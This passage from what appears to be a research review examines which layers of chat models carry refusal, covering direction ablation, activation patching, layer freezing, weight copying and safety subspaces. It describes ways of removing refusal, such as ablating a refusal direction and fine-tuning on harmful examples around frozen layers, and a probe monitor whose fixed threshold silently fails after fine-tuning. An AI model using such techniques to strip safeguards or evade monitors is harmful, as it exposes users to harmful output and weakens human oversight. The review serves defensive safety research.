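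Joad and colleagues compared kinds of refusal at only one layer, whereas Mohammad and Bayazıt recorded the first layer at which each kind of harmful prompt crosses a fixed threshold on the harm direction. In Llama, the average was layer 7.4 for jailbreaks, 9.1 for violence, 14.2 for direct harmful requests and 19.4 for social stereotypes, so a layer profile depends on the mix of harmful prompts. The early position of jailbreaks is surprising, since they are written to hide their purpose. The early layers may be responding to the elaborate style of these prompts more than to the harm in them.

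### Screening by cosine in a model that takes images

*Depth-Dependent Safety Geometry in Vision-Language Models* screened layers by cosine similarity, then tried two kinds of intervention. In the part of Qwen3-VL-4B that processes images, layers 7–10 and 18–22 stood out in the angles between safe and unsafe inputs. The paper then scaled the component along the difference-in-means direction by various factors at all image tokens. The table gives the share of unsafe and safe inputs that the model refused.

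| Component multiplied by | Layers 7–10: unsafe | Layers 7–10: safe | Layers 18–20: unsafe | Layers 18–20: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 84% | 32% | 84% | 32% |
| 2 | 94% | 60% | 82% | 32% |
| 3 | 70% | 44% | 84% | 38% |
| 5 | 6% | 8% | 80% | 66% |
| −1 | 82% | 30% | 82% | 26% |
| −3 | 96% | 88% | 84% | 20% |

The paper concludes that intervening on early layers can strongly increase or decrease refusal, while later layers clearly separate safe from unsafe inputs but intervening on them has little effect. The results support this contrast for unsafe inputs. At layer 20, projections onto the direction separate safe from unsafe inputs with little overlap, but no factor changed the refusal of unsafe inputs by more than four points.

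The claim about control is less convincing. Multiplying the component by −1 reverses it exactly, which should have had a large effect if refusal depended on this direction at layers 7–10, but refusals changed by only two points. Strengthening the component had no consistent effect: doubling it raised refusals of both unsafe and safe inputs, while multiplying it by 5 nearly eliminated them. At 5 and −3, the model refused safe and unsafe inputs at similar rates, so the intervention may have damaged the image information in general. Intervening at the later layers also had an effect, since multiplying by 5 there doubled refusals of safe inputs.

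Scaling the whole activation gave different results. Multiplying it by 1.15 at layers 18–22 raised refusals of unsafe inputs from 72 to 96 percent, and of safe inputs from 26 to 91 percent. At layers 7–10, the same change did almost nothing, but multiplying by 0.85 made the model refuse nearly everything. Which group of layers appears to matter more therefore depends on the intervention. The paper did not intervene at any image layers that the screening had passed over, so it can't show that the selected layers are unusual.

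### COSMIC and similarity after an intervention

The best evidence in favor of similarity scores comes from *COSMIC*, which uses them differently. It chooses a refusal direction, and the layer to take it from, in four steps:

1. Compute the difference-in-means direction at every layer and at each of the last five template tokens. These are the candidates.
2. Find the 10 percent of layers where harmful and harmless prompts have the lowest cosine similarity. These are the layers at which to measure the results.
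3. For each candidate, run harmless prompts with the direction added and harmful prompts with the direction removed. Record the average activations at the measuring layers.
4. Choose the candidate that makes the altered harmless prompts most similar to ordinary harmful ones, and the altered harmful prompts most similar to ordinary harmless ones.

The score for a candidate is the sum of two cosines:

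score = cos(harmless with direction added, harmful) + cos(harmful with direction removed, harmless)

Suppose that at a measuring layer the harmless average is (10, 0) and the harmful average is (10, 6), giving a cosine of 0.86. Later layers pass on most of candidate A's effect, so adding it moves the harmless average to (10, 5) and removing it moves the harmful average to (10, 1). The score sums the cosines between each moved average and the other group's original average, which gives 0.997 + 0.995 = 1.99. Later layers pass on little of candidate B's effect, so adding it moves the harmless average only to (10, 1) and removing it moves the harmful average only to (10, 5). Its score is 0.90 + 0.89 = 1.80. Both candidates could come from layers where harmful and harmless prompts are equally far apart, in which case a passive comparison could not distinguish them.

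The similarity in step 4 is therefore the outcome of a causal experiment, like the logit difference in activation patching. It measures how a change affects the rest of the network. The passive comparison in step 2 only determines the layers where that outcome is measured. A shared offset can still result in a strange choice of measuring layers, but this affects every candidate alike.

*COSMIC* tested this on eight chat models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The directions it chose suppressed and induced refusal about as well as those Arditi and colleagues' method chose using the model's first output token, though sometimes less well. In the seven models where both methods found a direction to remove, they chose the same layer in four and adjacent layers in three. The methods aren't fully independent, since they share candidate directions and some filters, but COSMIC doesn't use refusal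 words to choose among them.

*COSMIC* does not rely on the models' replies, which is an advantage when those replies are uninformative. In one experiment, a system prompt told the models to refuse everything while *COSMIC* was comparing candidates. A method that looks for refusals in the output could not tell the candidates apart under this prompt. In 10 of 12 cases, *COSMIC* still chose the same layer and token as it had without the prompt.

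The results changed when the prompts used to compute the directions also included this instruction. The model then refused both harmful and harmless requests, so the difference in means reflected only whether a request was harmful, not whether the model refused it. Removing the resulting direction made Llama-3.1-8B answer 84 percent of harmful prompts, up from 62 percent, but in Qwen2.5-72B the share fell from 88 to 17 percent. A direction for harmfulness may be enough to control refusal in one model but not in another, although *COSMIC* also chose a different layer in each case.

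High similarity after an intervention can be misleading if it is measured too close to the intervention. At the layer and token where a direction comes from, adding it makes the two averages match by construction, whatever the model does later. *COSMIC* reports such false positives among directions from late layers at the last token, which change the measured activations without changing refusal. It therefore excludes the last fifth of the layers and, for the last token, any layer beyond the point where the other tokens peak. It also drops directions that change the model's output probabilities on harmless prompts, so the method depends partly on outputs.

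In Gemma-2-27B-IT, the selection failed anyway. The direction selected for removal came from layer 0 at a template token, where every prompt has the same activation, so the difference in means should be zero. With that direction removed, the model answered none of the harmful prompts.

*COSMIC* also contains evidence against the passive score. In many of the layers it chose, harmful and harmless prompts have extremely similar representations, so picking the layer with the lowest similarity would have missed them. The paper acknowledges that it doesn't establish which layers directly cause refusal.

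### Sparing the strongest layer

In July 2026, a researcher tested how much refusal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct depends on a single layer. Removing each layer's own difference-in-means direction at that layer alone identified layer 12 as the strongest. The researcher then compared three larger interventions on 100 harmful prompts, using a list of keywords to detect refusals:

| Intervention | Prompts no longer refused | First-token refusal score |
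|---|---|---|
| Layer 12's direction removed at every layer | 97% | −3.67 |
| Each layer's own direction removed at that layer | 97% | −0.98 |
| The same, but sparing layer 12 | 98% | −0.96 |

Sparing layer 12 made no difference. The percentages are so close to the maximum that a difference might not show up in them, but the refusal scores, which have more room to vary, are also nearly identical. The researcher concluded that refusal is redundant across layers and that no single layer is necessary.

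The experiment is a weak test of that conclusion. The signal that layer 12 writes to the residual stream persists through layer 13, after which the intervention removes a direction that is probably almost the same. Sparing layer 12 therefore lets the signal survive for only one more layer. We would expect this result even if layer 12 were the only layer that wrote the signal. A test for redundancy would have to remove only layer 12's own contribution.

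The experiment shows that a layer can be a good source for a direction even when intervening at that layer isn't necessary. Layer 12's direction lowered the refusal score more than the layers' own directions did. The experiment covers one model, and the keyword list was unreliable. It flagged 15 of 100 ordinary replies to harmless prompts as refusals, but the researcher read them and found that none were.

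### Which layers different methods name

Two more methods focus on layers far from the middle of the network. In *RAS*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compute a refusal alignment score to check whether fine-tuning has made a model less safe, without generating replies. At each layer of the original model, they take a difference-in-means direction and measure how closely a fine-tuned version's activations on harmful prompts align with it. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct they average over layers 22 to 30, a window they chose by hand, looking for a large, steady gap between harmful and harmless prompts and for layers that distinguish safer from less safe versions.

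Across 18 fine-tuned models from three families, the score correlated at 0.93 with the share of harmful requests that the models did not fulfill. At least four of the 18 had been altered to weaken their refusal representations, which makes the task easier. The models used for calibration also included exceptions. Two Llama versions had similar alignment on direct harmful requests, 0.064 and 0.074, but one fulfilled 94 percent of harmful requests and the other 28 percent.

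Huang and colleagues computed the directions and measured alignment on the same prompts, with only 11 of each kind. With so few prompts, a direction could reflect peculiarities of the prompts used to compute it. They checked this with four more sets of prompts, and alignment was only slightly lower on new prompts (0.287) than on those used to compute the direction (0.298).

The other method doesn't use similarity. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing*, deleted blocks of consecutive layers until the model gave a harmful reply to a harmful prompt. They counted how often each layer was in such a block and called the most frequent ones safety layers. These were layers 4 to 6 in Llama2-7B and 2 to 6 in Mistral-7B. The researchers chose to keep the top three layers in Llama2-7B and the top five in Mistral-7B, so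 the widths of these ranges aren't evidence of how many layers matter.

The table lists the layers identified in Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. "Removal" means deleting a component along a direction, and "replacement" means setting that component to the harmless average.

| Model | Layers | Method | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 4–6 | Deleting blocks of layers (Zhao, Li and colleagues) | Harmful replies |
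| Llama-2-7b-chat | 6–14 | Cosine gap, then scaling weights (Shen Li and colleagues) | Refusals of harmless prompts |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6–12 | Cosine gap, then scaling weights (Shen Li and colleagues) | Refusals of harmless prompts |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12 | Source of a direction for removal at all layers (Arditi and colleagues' method) | First output token |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 11 | Source of a direction for removal at all layers (*COSMIC*) | Similarity after intervention |
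| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12 | Replacement at one layer (*COSMIC*) | Similarity after intervention |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 11 | Source of a direction for removal at all layers (Arditi and colleagues' method) | First output token |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 10 | Source of a direction for removal at all layers (*COSMIC*) | Similarity after intervention |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12 | Removal at one layer (July 2026 experiment) | Replies that changed from refusal |
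| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 14 | Replacement at one layer (*COSMIC*) | Similarity after intervention |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 14 | Replacement at one of four layers (Rumbelow) | Harmful requests answered |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 14–18 | Fastest rise of the harm signal, then removal at one layer (Mohammad and Bayazıt) | Refusals of jailbreaks |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17 | Clearest separation (Rumbelow) | Harmful prompts in wholly harmful regions |
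| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 22–30 | Cosine gap and comparison of model versions (Huang and colleagues) | Alignment with the refusal direction |

Differences of one layer in this table mean little, since papers number layers differently.

The largest disagreement, between layers 22–30 and the rest, arises because the studies have different purposes. Huang and colleagues want to detect a loss of refusal wherever in the network it began. Late layers suit this purpose because the residual stream carries earlier changes forward, so damage at layer 8 or layer 18 can show up at layer 25. Their result doesn't imply that layers 22–30 compute refusal, and the weak effect of removing the harm direction at layer 30 suggests that intervening so late would achieve little.

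The result for layers 10 to 12 also differs from the others in what it measures. The difference in means at these layers gives a good direction to remove, but because that direction is then removed throughout the network, the result doesn't show where the removal takes effect.

The single-layer interventions on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct point to fairly similar layers (12, 14, 14 and 14–18). Two of the results may conflict at layer 17, where Rumbelow's replacement had little effect, although Mohammad and Bayazıt's range of 14–18 includes it. They give one refusal rate for the whole range, so their effect could come mostly from its lower end. The two studies also used different directions and prompts.

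The disagreement over Llama 2 is harder to explain away. Zhao, Li and colleagues changed whole layers, as did Shen Li and colleagues. Both groups claim to have found the layers that recognize harmful requests, but their bands share only layer 6. Each method has a bias that could account for this. Deleting an early layer removes information that all later layers need, so a model could stop refusing because it can no longer process the request properly. The deletion search also starts at layer 1 and stops at the first harmful reply, which may favor early layers. Strengthening a layer can increase refusals by amplifying a signal that an earlier layer produced.

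Zhao, Li and colleagues also conclude that almost none of the later layers take part in refusing harmful requests. Deleting layers can't establish this, because other layers may compensate for a missing one. Researchers could delete and, separately, strengthen each layer of the same Llama 2 chat model, and score both interventions on the same harmful and harmless prompts. This would show whether the two bands reflect different roles or at least one of them is wrong.

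## Whether the located layers are reproducible and can be protected

When two methods locate safety behavior in different layers, they may be measuring different things. That can't explain why the same method would give different layers after researchers change the prompts, so repeating a method on new data tests the localization itself. A more practical test is to freeze the weights of the located layers during further training, which might preserve refusal if it depends on only those layers.

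### Three criteria for a safety region

Zongmin Li and colleagues define a "safety region" as any set of weights whose modification directly influences a model's safety behavior. They propose three criteria for such a region. Reliability means changing the region changes how the model responds to harmful requests. Locality means changing it leaves the model's other abilities intact. Convergent identifiability means a method finds the same region regardless of which harmful prompts researchers use. Earlier work had tested the first two criteria to some extent, but not the third.

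They tested four methods that work at different scales. SNIP & Wanda, which they count as one method with two scoring rules, picks out individual weights. SafeNeuron picks out neurons, meaning rows or columns of a weight matrix. NLSR picks out weights in a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can train in place of the full model. SafeLayer is their name for the two-stage procedure behind the safety-layers claim.

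They ran each of the first three methods on ten sets of harmful prompts, the original study's own set and nine new ones, and measured how far the ten resulting regions overlapped:

overlap = components in all ten regions / components in at least one region

They then ran the same methods on ordinary instructions, removed every component that also scored highly there, and measured the overlap again.

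| Method | What it selects | Overlap | Overlap after removing components important for ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Single weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Single weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Neurons | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | Adapter weights | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |
| SafeLayer | Layers | No region identified | No region identified |

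Most of these overlaps are far above chance. Ten random selections of 9 percent of the weights in a 7-billion-parameter model would share less than one weight on average. The measure is strict, because a weight missing from even one region counts against the overlap. If 80 percent of each region were common to all ten and the rest were unique to that region, the overlap would be only 0.29. So the methods find something stable, but the second column of figures suggests that much of it also serves ordinary instructions.

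Resampling from one source can make a method look more stable than it is. The nine new prompt sets for SafeNeuron all came from one large dataset. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, adding the last of these nine sets to the comparison lowered the overlap after removal by only 3.3 percent, so the overlap seemed to have converged. When Zongmin Li and colleagues reversed the order and added the original study's set last, the overlap fell by 23.7 percent.

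### Which stage of the layer method failed

The layer method first looks for a cosine gap, then sets the layer boundaries by scaling weights and counting refusals of harmless prompts. The first stage reproduced well when Zongmin Li and colleagues compared the original harmful prompts and nine new sets with the same harmless prompts. In all four models, the gap stayed flat, then widened, then leveled off at about the same layers for every harmful set.

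This is good evidence that the profile doesn't depend on one particular list of harmful prompts, but weaker evidence that it shows where refusal happens, because some artifacts are equally reproducible. A shared offset that changes with depth would produce much the same curve for any harmful prompts, and so would the identical template token that forces the gap to start at zero. The test also used the same harmless prompts throughout, so it didn't check whether the profile depends on them.

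The second stage failed in two ways. The original code for counting refusals wasn't available, so Zongmin Li and colleagues tried both a keyword search and GPT-4 as a judge. GPT-4 agreed closely with a human rater, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of at least 0.88 for every model. Neither method reproduced the published number of refusals for the unmodified Llama 2 model. For Phi-3, the search for an upper boundary seemed to run to the last layer instead of stopping at layer 15, as published.

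They then repeated the search for the upper boundary with two new sets of harmless but alarming prompts. The procedure assumes a single peak in refusals, but Llama 2 had several. Across the prompt sets, refusals peaked when the scaled range ended at layer 16, 20, 24 or 29 in Llama 2, and at layer 13, 16 or 28 in Llama 3. Gemma's curve on the original prompts was too smooth to give a precise boundary, and Phi-3 had no usable minimum on either new set.

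The published boundaries therefore have less support than the cosine profile, even though they come from an experiment that changes the model. A causal method can still give unstable results if its outcome depends on the prompts. The failure doesn't rule out a rough middle region that affects refusal, but it is evidence against a band as precise as layers 6 to 12.

### Freezing the safety layers

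*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* also proposes a defense called safely partial-parameter fine-tuning. Training normally computes a gradient for every weight, which indicates how to change that weight to fit the new data. The defense sets the gradients in the safety layers to zero, so those layers keep their original weights while the others learn from the data.

One test used implicit-attack data, which can weaken refusal without containing openly harmful requests. The rate of harmful answers rose by 58.03 percentage points after full fine-tuning, but by 2.84 points when the safety layers were frozen.

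This large difference has two possible explanations. The frozen layers may hold something that refusal needs, or freezing any comparable share of the network may limit the damage. Freezing the same number of layers elsewhere would help distinguish these. Other results on freezing conflict. According to Zongmin Li and colleagues, freezing safety neurons preserved refusal in the SafeNeuron study, but freezing the regions identified in the single-weight study did not stop fine-tuning attacks.

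Lee and colleagues say the published tests of the defense used either backdoor data, which trains a hidden response to a trigger, or ordinary instructions. An early abstract of *Safety Layers of Aligned Large Language Models* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2024) likewise describes the threat as "non-malicious backdoor data or normal data". A defense that works against such data may not work against training examples chosen to remove refusal.

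### Where the original model's activations restore refusal

Lee and colleagues tested that harder case by fine-tuning six chat models from four families on between 5 and 100 harmful examples. Before fine-tuning, the models refused at least 91 percent of test prompts from AdvBench. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, they refused at most 6 percent.

To find where refusal could be recovered, Lee and colleagues ran the original and fine-tuned models side by side on the same tokens. At one layer, they replaced the fine-tuned model's residual stream with the original model's at every token of the prompt and reply, and the fine-tuned model's later layers continued from there. They call this form of activation patching between two versions of a model lockstep patching.

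In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, refusal recovered abruptly between layers 12 and 15. Patching at layer 12 restored refusal on at most 5 percent of prompts, but patching at layer 15 restored it on 77 to 91 percent. The researchers define the transition depth as the earliest measured layer where refusal reaches half the level obtained by patching the last layer. This was layer 15 in all three training runs compared. Patching in activations from a harmless prompt restored almost no refusals.

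Patching the last layer reproduces the original model's output, so there had to be a transition at some layer, but its location is more informative. If the original activations at layer 15 are enough to restore refusal, the altered weights in layers 16 to 31 can't prevent it by themselves. Layers 0 to 15 therefore seem to be the ones to protect.

The transition depth is only moderately precise because the main measurements covered eight layers per model, spaced three layers apart in the 32-layer models and four or five apart in the deeper ones. With 100 harmful examples, the average transition was about halfway through the network in four models, but 65 percent of the way through Qwen2.5-14B and 81 percent through Yi-1.5-9B. In all six models, the transition was deeper with 100 examples than with the smallest number that removed refusal. The transition depth therefore depends on the particular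 kind of damage as well as on the model.

The transition depth is also not where the original model finishes writing its refusal direction. Lee and colleagues tested four models for this, and the last layer to write that direction was above the transition depth in two and below it in the other two.

### Freezing did not preserve refusal

The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with every layer up to roughly the transition depth frozen. As a control, they froze the same number of layers at the other end of the network. They also tested the four published safety-layer bands, comparing each with an equally wide band higher up. The table shows the share of AdvBench prompts the models refused after training on 100 harmful examples, as a range over three runs.

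| Model | Layers frozen | Before fine-tuning | Nothing frozen | Located layers frozen | Same number frozen elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0–17 of 32 | 92–96% | 0% | 0–1% | 0% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 0–15 of 32 | 99–100% | 1–6% | 0–3% | 1–4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0–16 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–2% | 0–2% | 6–7% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0–20 of 40 | 99–100% | 0–2% | 0–1% | 0–2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0–31 of 48 | 97–99% | 0–1% | 0% | 2–7% |
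| Yi-1.5-9B | 0–39 of 48 | 91–93% | 0% | 0–1% | 0–1% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6–12 of 32 (published) | 98–100% | 0–1% | 0–1% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 6–14 of 32 (published) | 99–100% | 1–13% | 0–10% | 5–14% |
| gemma-2b-it | 6–11 of 18 (published) | 93–97% | 1–9% | 12–19% | 4–15% |
| Phi-3-mini-4k | 11–15 of 32 (published) | 99–100% | 1% | 1–5% | 0–3% |

The Llama-3.1-8B result shows that a model can stop refusing harmful requests even when similarity scores for its early and middle layers are unchanged. Because layers 0 to 17 were frozen during fine-tuning, their activations on any prompt are identical to the original model's, so a cosine, CKA or RSA profile of those layers would be identical too. Yet the original model refused more than nine in ten harmful requests, while the fine-tuned model refused almost none.

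The comparison between the published bands and the control is less conclusive than it looks, because freezing either set of layers left so few refusals that a real difference would be hard to detect. Freezing the published band clearly helped only in Gemma, and even there the control did better in one of three runs. A fairer comparison would use fewer harmful examples, so that some refusals remained.

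### Refusals that a phrase search missed

The "near zero" figure also depends on how Lee and colleagues counted refusals. They counted a reply as a refusal if it was coherent and contained a stock phrase. They also used LlamaGuard to label replies safe or unsafe, and by that measure freezing the located layers did help in all six models. In OLMo-2-13B, for example, the share of unsafe replies fell from 89–95 percent to 23–63 percent, while freezing the same number of layers elsewhere left it at 89–96 percent.

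Some replies contained no refusal phrase, but LlamaGuard still rated them safe. Freezing the located layers raised the share of such replies from 7 to 30 percent across the six models combined. Almost all of these replies were fluent, and two-thirds included a legal or ethical warning. When one model was asked to teach people how to harass others online, it answered that it is best to be respectful and kind, which most readers would call a refusal.

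Freezing therefore preserved some safe behavior that the headline figure doesn't reflect, and the position of the frozen layers mattered. But the protection was still poor, with 89 to 92 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's replies remaining unsafe.

### The damage moved to other layers

To see how the models had lost refusal despite the frozen layers, Lee and colleagues repeated the patching. In Llama-3.1-8B, the transition moved from layer 15 to layer 27 or 28. Patching at a frozen layer replaces activations with identical ones, so the transition had to move above layer 17, but it did not have to move another ten layers. When the researchers froze only layers 0 to 5, which left layer 15 trainable, the transition stayed at 15. In the other five models, it ended up between two and nine layers above the frozen layers.

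The restricted training also changed the remaining weights more. As the researchers froze more of Llama, the total weight change fell to 55 percent of its size in unrestricted training, but the average change in each unfrozen module rose to 157 percent.

Training only the last layer reduced refusals to 13 percent or less in four of the six models, while the two OLMo models kept 66 to 96 percent of theirs. Training only the first four layers left at most 32 percent in every model. Freezing a band of middle layers therefore leaves other layers where training can remove refusal.

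### When freezing does help

The results were much better with fewer harmful examples. The next table again shows the share of AdvBench prompts refused.

| Model | Harmful examples | Nothing frozen | Located layers frozen | Same number frozen elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0–5% | 91–96% | 16–24% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 25 | 10–18% | 95–98% | 30–50% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 25 | 1–5% | 21–52% | 1–5% |
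| Qwen2.5-14B | 25 | 0–2% | 33–60% | 26–35% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 10 | 5–13% | 85–93% | 80–87% |

In Llama and OLMo-2-7B, freezing the located layers preserved nearly all refusals, and freezing layers elsewhere did much worse. The benefit was partial in Tulu and Qwen. In Yi, the control worked almost as well, which isn't surprising when both versions freeze 40 of 48 layers. (OLMo-2-13B kept refusing at the low doses tested, so there was no damage to prevent.)

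This is the study's clearest evidence that a layer's position matters. But the comparison is roughly between freezing the lower part of the network and freezing the upper part, so any of the lower layers could be responsible.

Freezing layers could help a company that fine-tunes models on customers' data, because it can protect against a small amount of accidental contamination. Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with layers 0 to 17 frozen on 100 examples, 5 percent of which were harmful. The model still refused 74 to 92 percent of harmful prompts and learned the intended task. When 15 percent of the examples were harmful, it refused only 8 to 14 percent of harmful prompts, so freezing does not protect against someone who controls how much harmful data goes in.

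### Harmful prompts are distinguishable even in base models

After fine-tuning removed refusal, the models' activations still differed between harmful and harmless prompts. Lee and colleagues trained linear probes on each original model's last-token activations at four depths, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned models. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.750 to 0.995. In 67 of 72 tests, the probe did better than a classifier that used only the words in the prompts.

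The probes' decision thresholds were less reliable. In 49 of the 72 tests, a probe with its original threshold was at most 60 percent accurate, where guessing would give 50 percent. Fine-tuning had shifted the scores of harmful and harmless prompts together, which preserved their ranking but left the threshold in the wrong place. AUROC doesn't reflect such a shift, so a monitor that raised an alarm above a fixed score could fail even though its AUROC remained high.

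The earlier comparison of probes in base and chat models comes from the same study and covered Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-7B and OLMo-2-13B. The researchers trained new probes in each model on 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts from a single dataset, and gave the base and chat versions identical tokens. They avoided the common pairing of AdvBench with Alpaca because word frequencies alone separate the two datasets with an AUROC of 0.992.

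On these prompts, AUROCs ranged from 0.907 to 0.944 in the base models and from 0.946 to 0.976 in their chat versions, all above 0.846, the highest AUROC from word frequencies. The chat version scored 0.026 to 0.043 higher at each of the four depths, so the improvement wasn't confined to one part of the network.

This can be consistent with the lack of a visible cosine gap in the base models that Shen Li and colleagues examined, because a probe can find a difference along one direction that is too small to noticeably change the angle between whole vectors. In the earlier five-layer example, the gap at layer 5 was only 0.2 degrees because the shared offset was so large, but a probe that read the shifted coordinate there would have an AUROC of 0.98, higher than for any of the base models.

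Alignment could therefore make a gap visible by reducing what all activations share, without changing the difference between the two groups. The two studies used different base models and prompts, so measuring both the cosine gap and probe accuracy in the same models would be a better test. For now, the claim that alignment produces safety layers fits the cosine profiles better than the probe results.

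### Copying weights from a safer model

Copying weights into a model that lacks refusal training tests whether the weights in certain layers are enough to create refusals, which freezing does not test. Zong and colleagues did this with two pairs of models. The models in each pair had the same architecture, but only one had received safety training. The researchers copied selected weights from the safer model into the other, then tested the modified model on harmful prompts that the safer model had refused and the other had answered.

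Copying MLP weights produced far more refusals than copying attention weights. In the first pair, based on a 28-layer Qwen model, copying all the MLPs produced 19, 17 and 27 refusals on three sets of 30 prompts, while copying all the attention modules produced 5, 2 and 10. In the second pair, based on Llama-3.1-8B, copying the MLPs produced 21, 4 and 17 refusals, and copying the attention modules produced 5, 0 and 0.

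The researchers then divided the MLPs into blocks of four layers and searched for the best combination, adding one block at a time. Layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches, one for each combination of pair and prompt set. These layers are inside the published safety-layer bands for Llama 2 and Llama 3, though neither of those chat models was in this experiment.

The agreement across six searches is weaker evidence than it sounds. On one prompt set, five of the seven blocks in the Qwen pair tied with three refusals each, and no block in the Llama pair produced any refusals. In both cases, layers 8 to 11 came first because of a tie-breaking rule that favored safe answers other than refusals. Copying layers 8 to 11 into the Llama base model produced only three refusals on the 90 prompts across all three sets.

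A larger test on the Qwen pair used 100 harmful prompts:

| Weights copied | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|
| All MLPs | 61 |
| All attention modules | 8 |
| MLPs in layers 8–11 | 13 |
| MLPs in layers 20–23 | 11 |
| MLPs in layers 4–7 | 8 |
| All weights in the first half of the network | 24 |
| All weights in the second half | 44 |

Layers 8 to 11 again did best among the single blocks, but the difference between 13 refusals and 11 is too small to establish that these layers have a special role. The second half of the network, which doesn't include layers 8 to 11, restored more refusals than the first half. Useful MLP weights may well be concentrated in the middle, but most of what is needed to restore refusal is elsewhere or depends on several blocks working together.

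The effects of the blocks also don't simply add together. On one prompt set, copying six of the Qwen model's seven blocks produced 24 refusals, but copying all seven produced 19. In the 100-prompt test, copying all the MLPs also made the model refuse 33 of 100 harmless prompts. A layer can therefore increase refusals in one combination and reduce them in another, so scoring each layer separately is a poor guide to what the layers do together.

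### Safety training and ordinary learning share directions

Refusal could also be spread across many layers but confined to particular directions within them. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version and found the main directions of change. The set of all combinations of these directions is a subspace.

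They then fine-tuned the aligned models, once on mathematics problems and once on harmful examples, and kept only the part of each weight change inside this subspace. The subspace's main directions were unusually effective for both kinds of training, whereas a subspace specific to safety should have affected harmful behavior much more than mathematical ability. Removing these directions from a model trained on a mixture of the two reduced both mathematical ability and harmfulness. They repeated the tests in individual layers and found none that separated safety from other learning.

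Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the subspaces directly. If the columns of Q and R are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span two subspaces, and k is the smaller number of directions, then

overlap = ‖QᵀR‖² / k

The overlap score is 0 if two subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if one contains the other. The strongest overlap was between the weight changes from mathematics training and those from harmful training. If there were a shared safety subspace, the strongest overlap would be expected between alignment and harmful training.

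This is good evidence against a simple defense that blocks changes in a few "safety directions" and leaves other learning alone. The evidence from activations is weaker. The researchers compared mathematics prompts with two harmful sets and found that the harmful sets didn't consistently overlap more with each other than with the mathematics prompts. They conclude that safety isn't linearly separable, but overlapping subspaces don't imply that.

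Suppose harmless prompts have activations at (1, 2) and (−1, 2), and harmful ones at (1, −2) and (−1, −2). Both groups span the same plane, so the overlap is 1, but the second coordinate still separates them perfectly. The activation result can therefore be compatible with the high probe accuracy that Lee and colleagues found, because harmful and harmless prompts can have different averages within a shared subspace.

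### Does failed protection refute the localization?

Research on factual knowledge is a precedent for separating these questions. Researchers can use causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to find the layer where a model seems to recall a fact, and they can edit the model's weights to change that fact. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues examined whether finding the layer helps with editing the fact. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, the layer that causal tracing identifies is not the best one to edit.

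The same reasoning applies to freezing. Suppose layers 8 to 12 compute a harm signal that the original model needs to refuse. Freezing them preserves the computation, but training can make later layers stop using the result. If earlier layers are free to change, training can also alter the input to the frozen layers. Refusal would then disappear even though the localization was correct. The frozen Llama model is a clear example, since it still computed everything the original model did about the prompt through layer 17.

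Failed protection therefore refutes the claim that preserving certain layers is enough to preserve refusal, but not the weaker claim that those layers take part in it. Zongmin Li and colleagues suggest that other neurons may take over the function of a frozen region. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, other layers instead learned to override refusal.

Some results count against the localization itself. The method hasn't established which layers matter if the boundaries change with the prompts, as they did in the scaling stage. If freezing or ablating a random band of the same width has the same effect, the chosen band isn't special for that purpose, provided the experiment could have shown a difference.

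Lee and colleagues propose five checks for anyone basing a defense on a localization. Their examples come from freezing and from repairs they tried after fine-tuning. One repair, which removed the two strongest directions from the weight change, restored 76 to 100 percent refusal in four models under one training setup but failed under others.

1. Test the defense against an attacker who knows about it. Both freezing and the repair then left models with almost no refusals.
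2. Report the range in which it works. Freezing protected Llama-3.1-8B against 5 or 10 harmful examples, but not 25.
3. Measure refusals of harmless prompts. Adding the refusal direction back to a Qwen model restored 98 percent refusal on harmful prompts, but also made the model refuse 66 percent of harmless ones.
4. Compare it with a matched control. Against two attacks designed to defeat the repair, a more elaborate method of filtering the weight change did no better than shrinking the change by the same amount.
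5. Give the defender a way to notice failure. A detector based on the pattern of weight changes flagged only 3 of 14 failed repairs.

The matched control most directly tests whether a layer profile locates anything, and it is easy to add to an ablation or patching study. The other four checks mainly concern whether a defense would work in practice.

Located layers can also be useful without being frozen. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) uses activations from "safety-sensitive" layers to find training examples that could weaken refusal, including examples that look harmless. Removing those examples reduced the loss of safety during fine-tuning. This approach can work even if refusal also depends on other layers, as long as the chosen layers' activations provide useful information about the training data.
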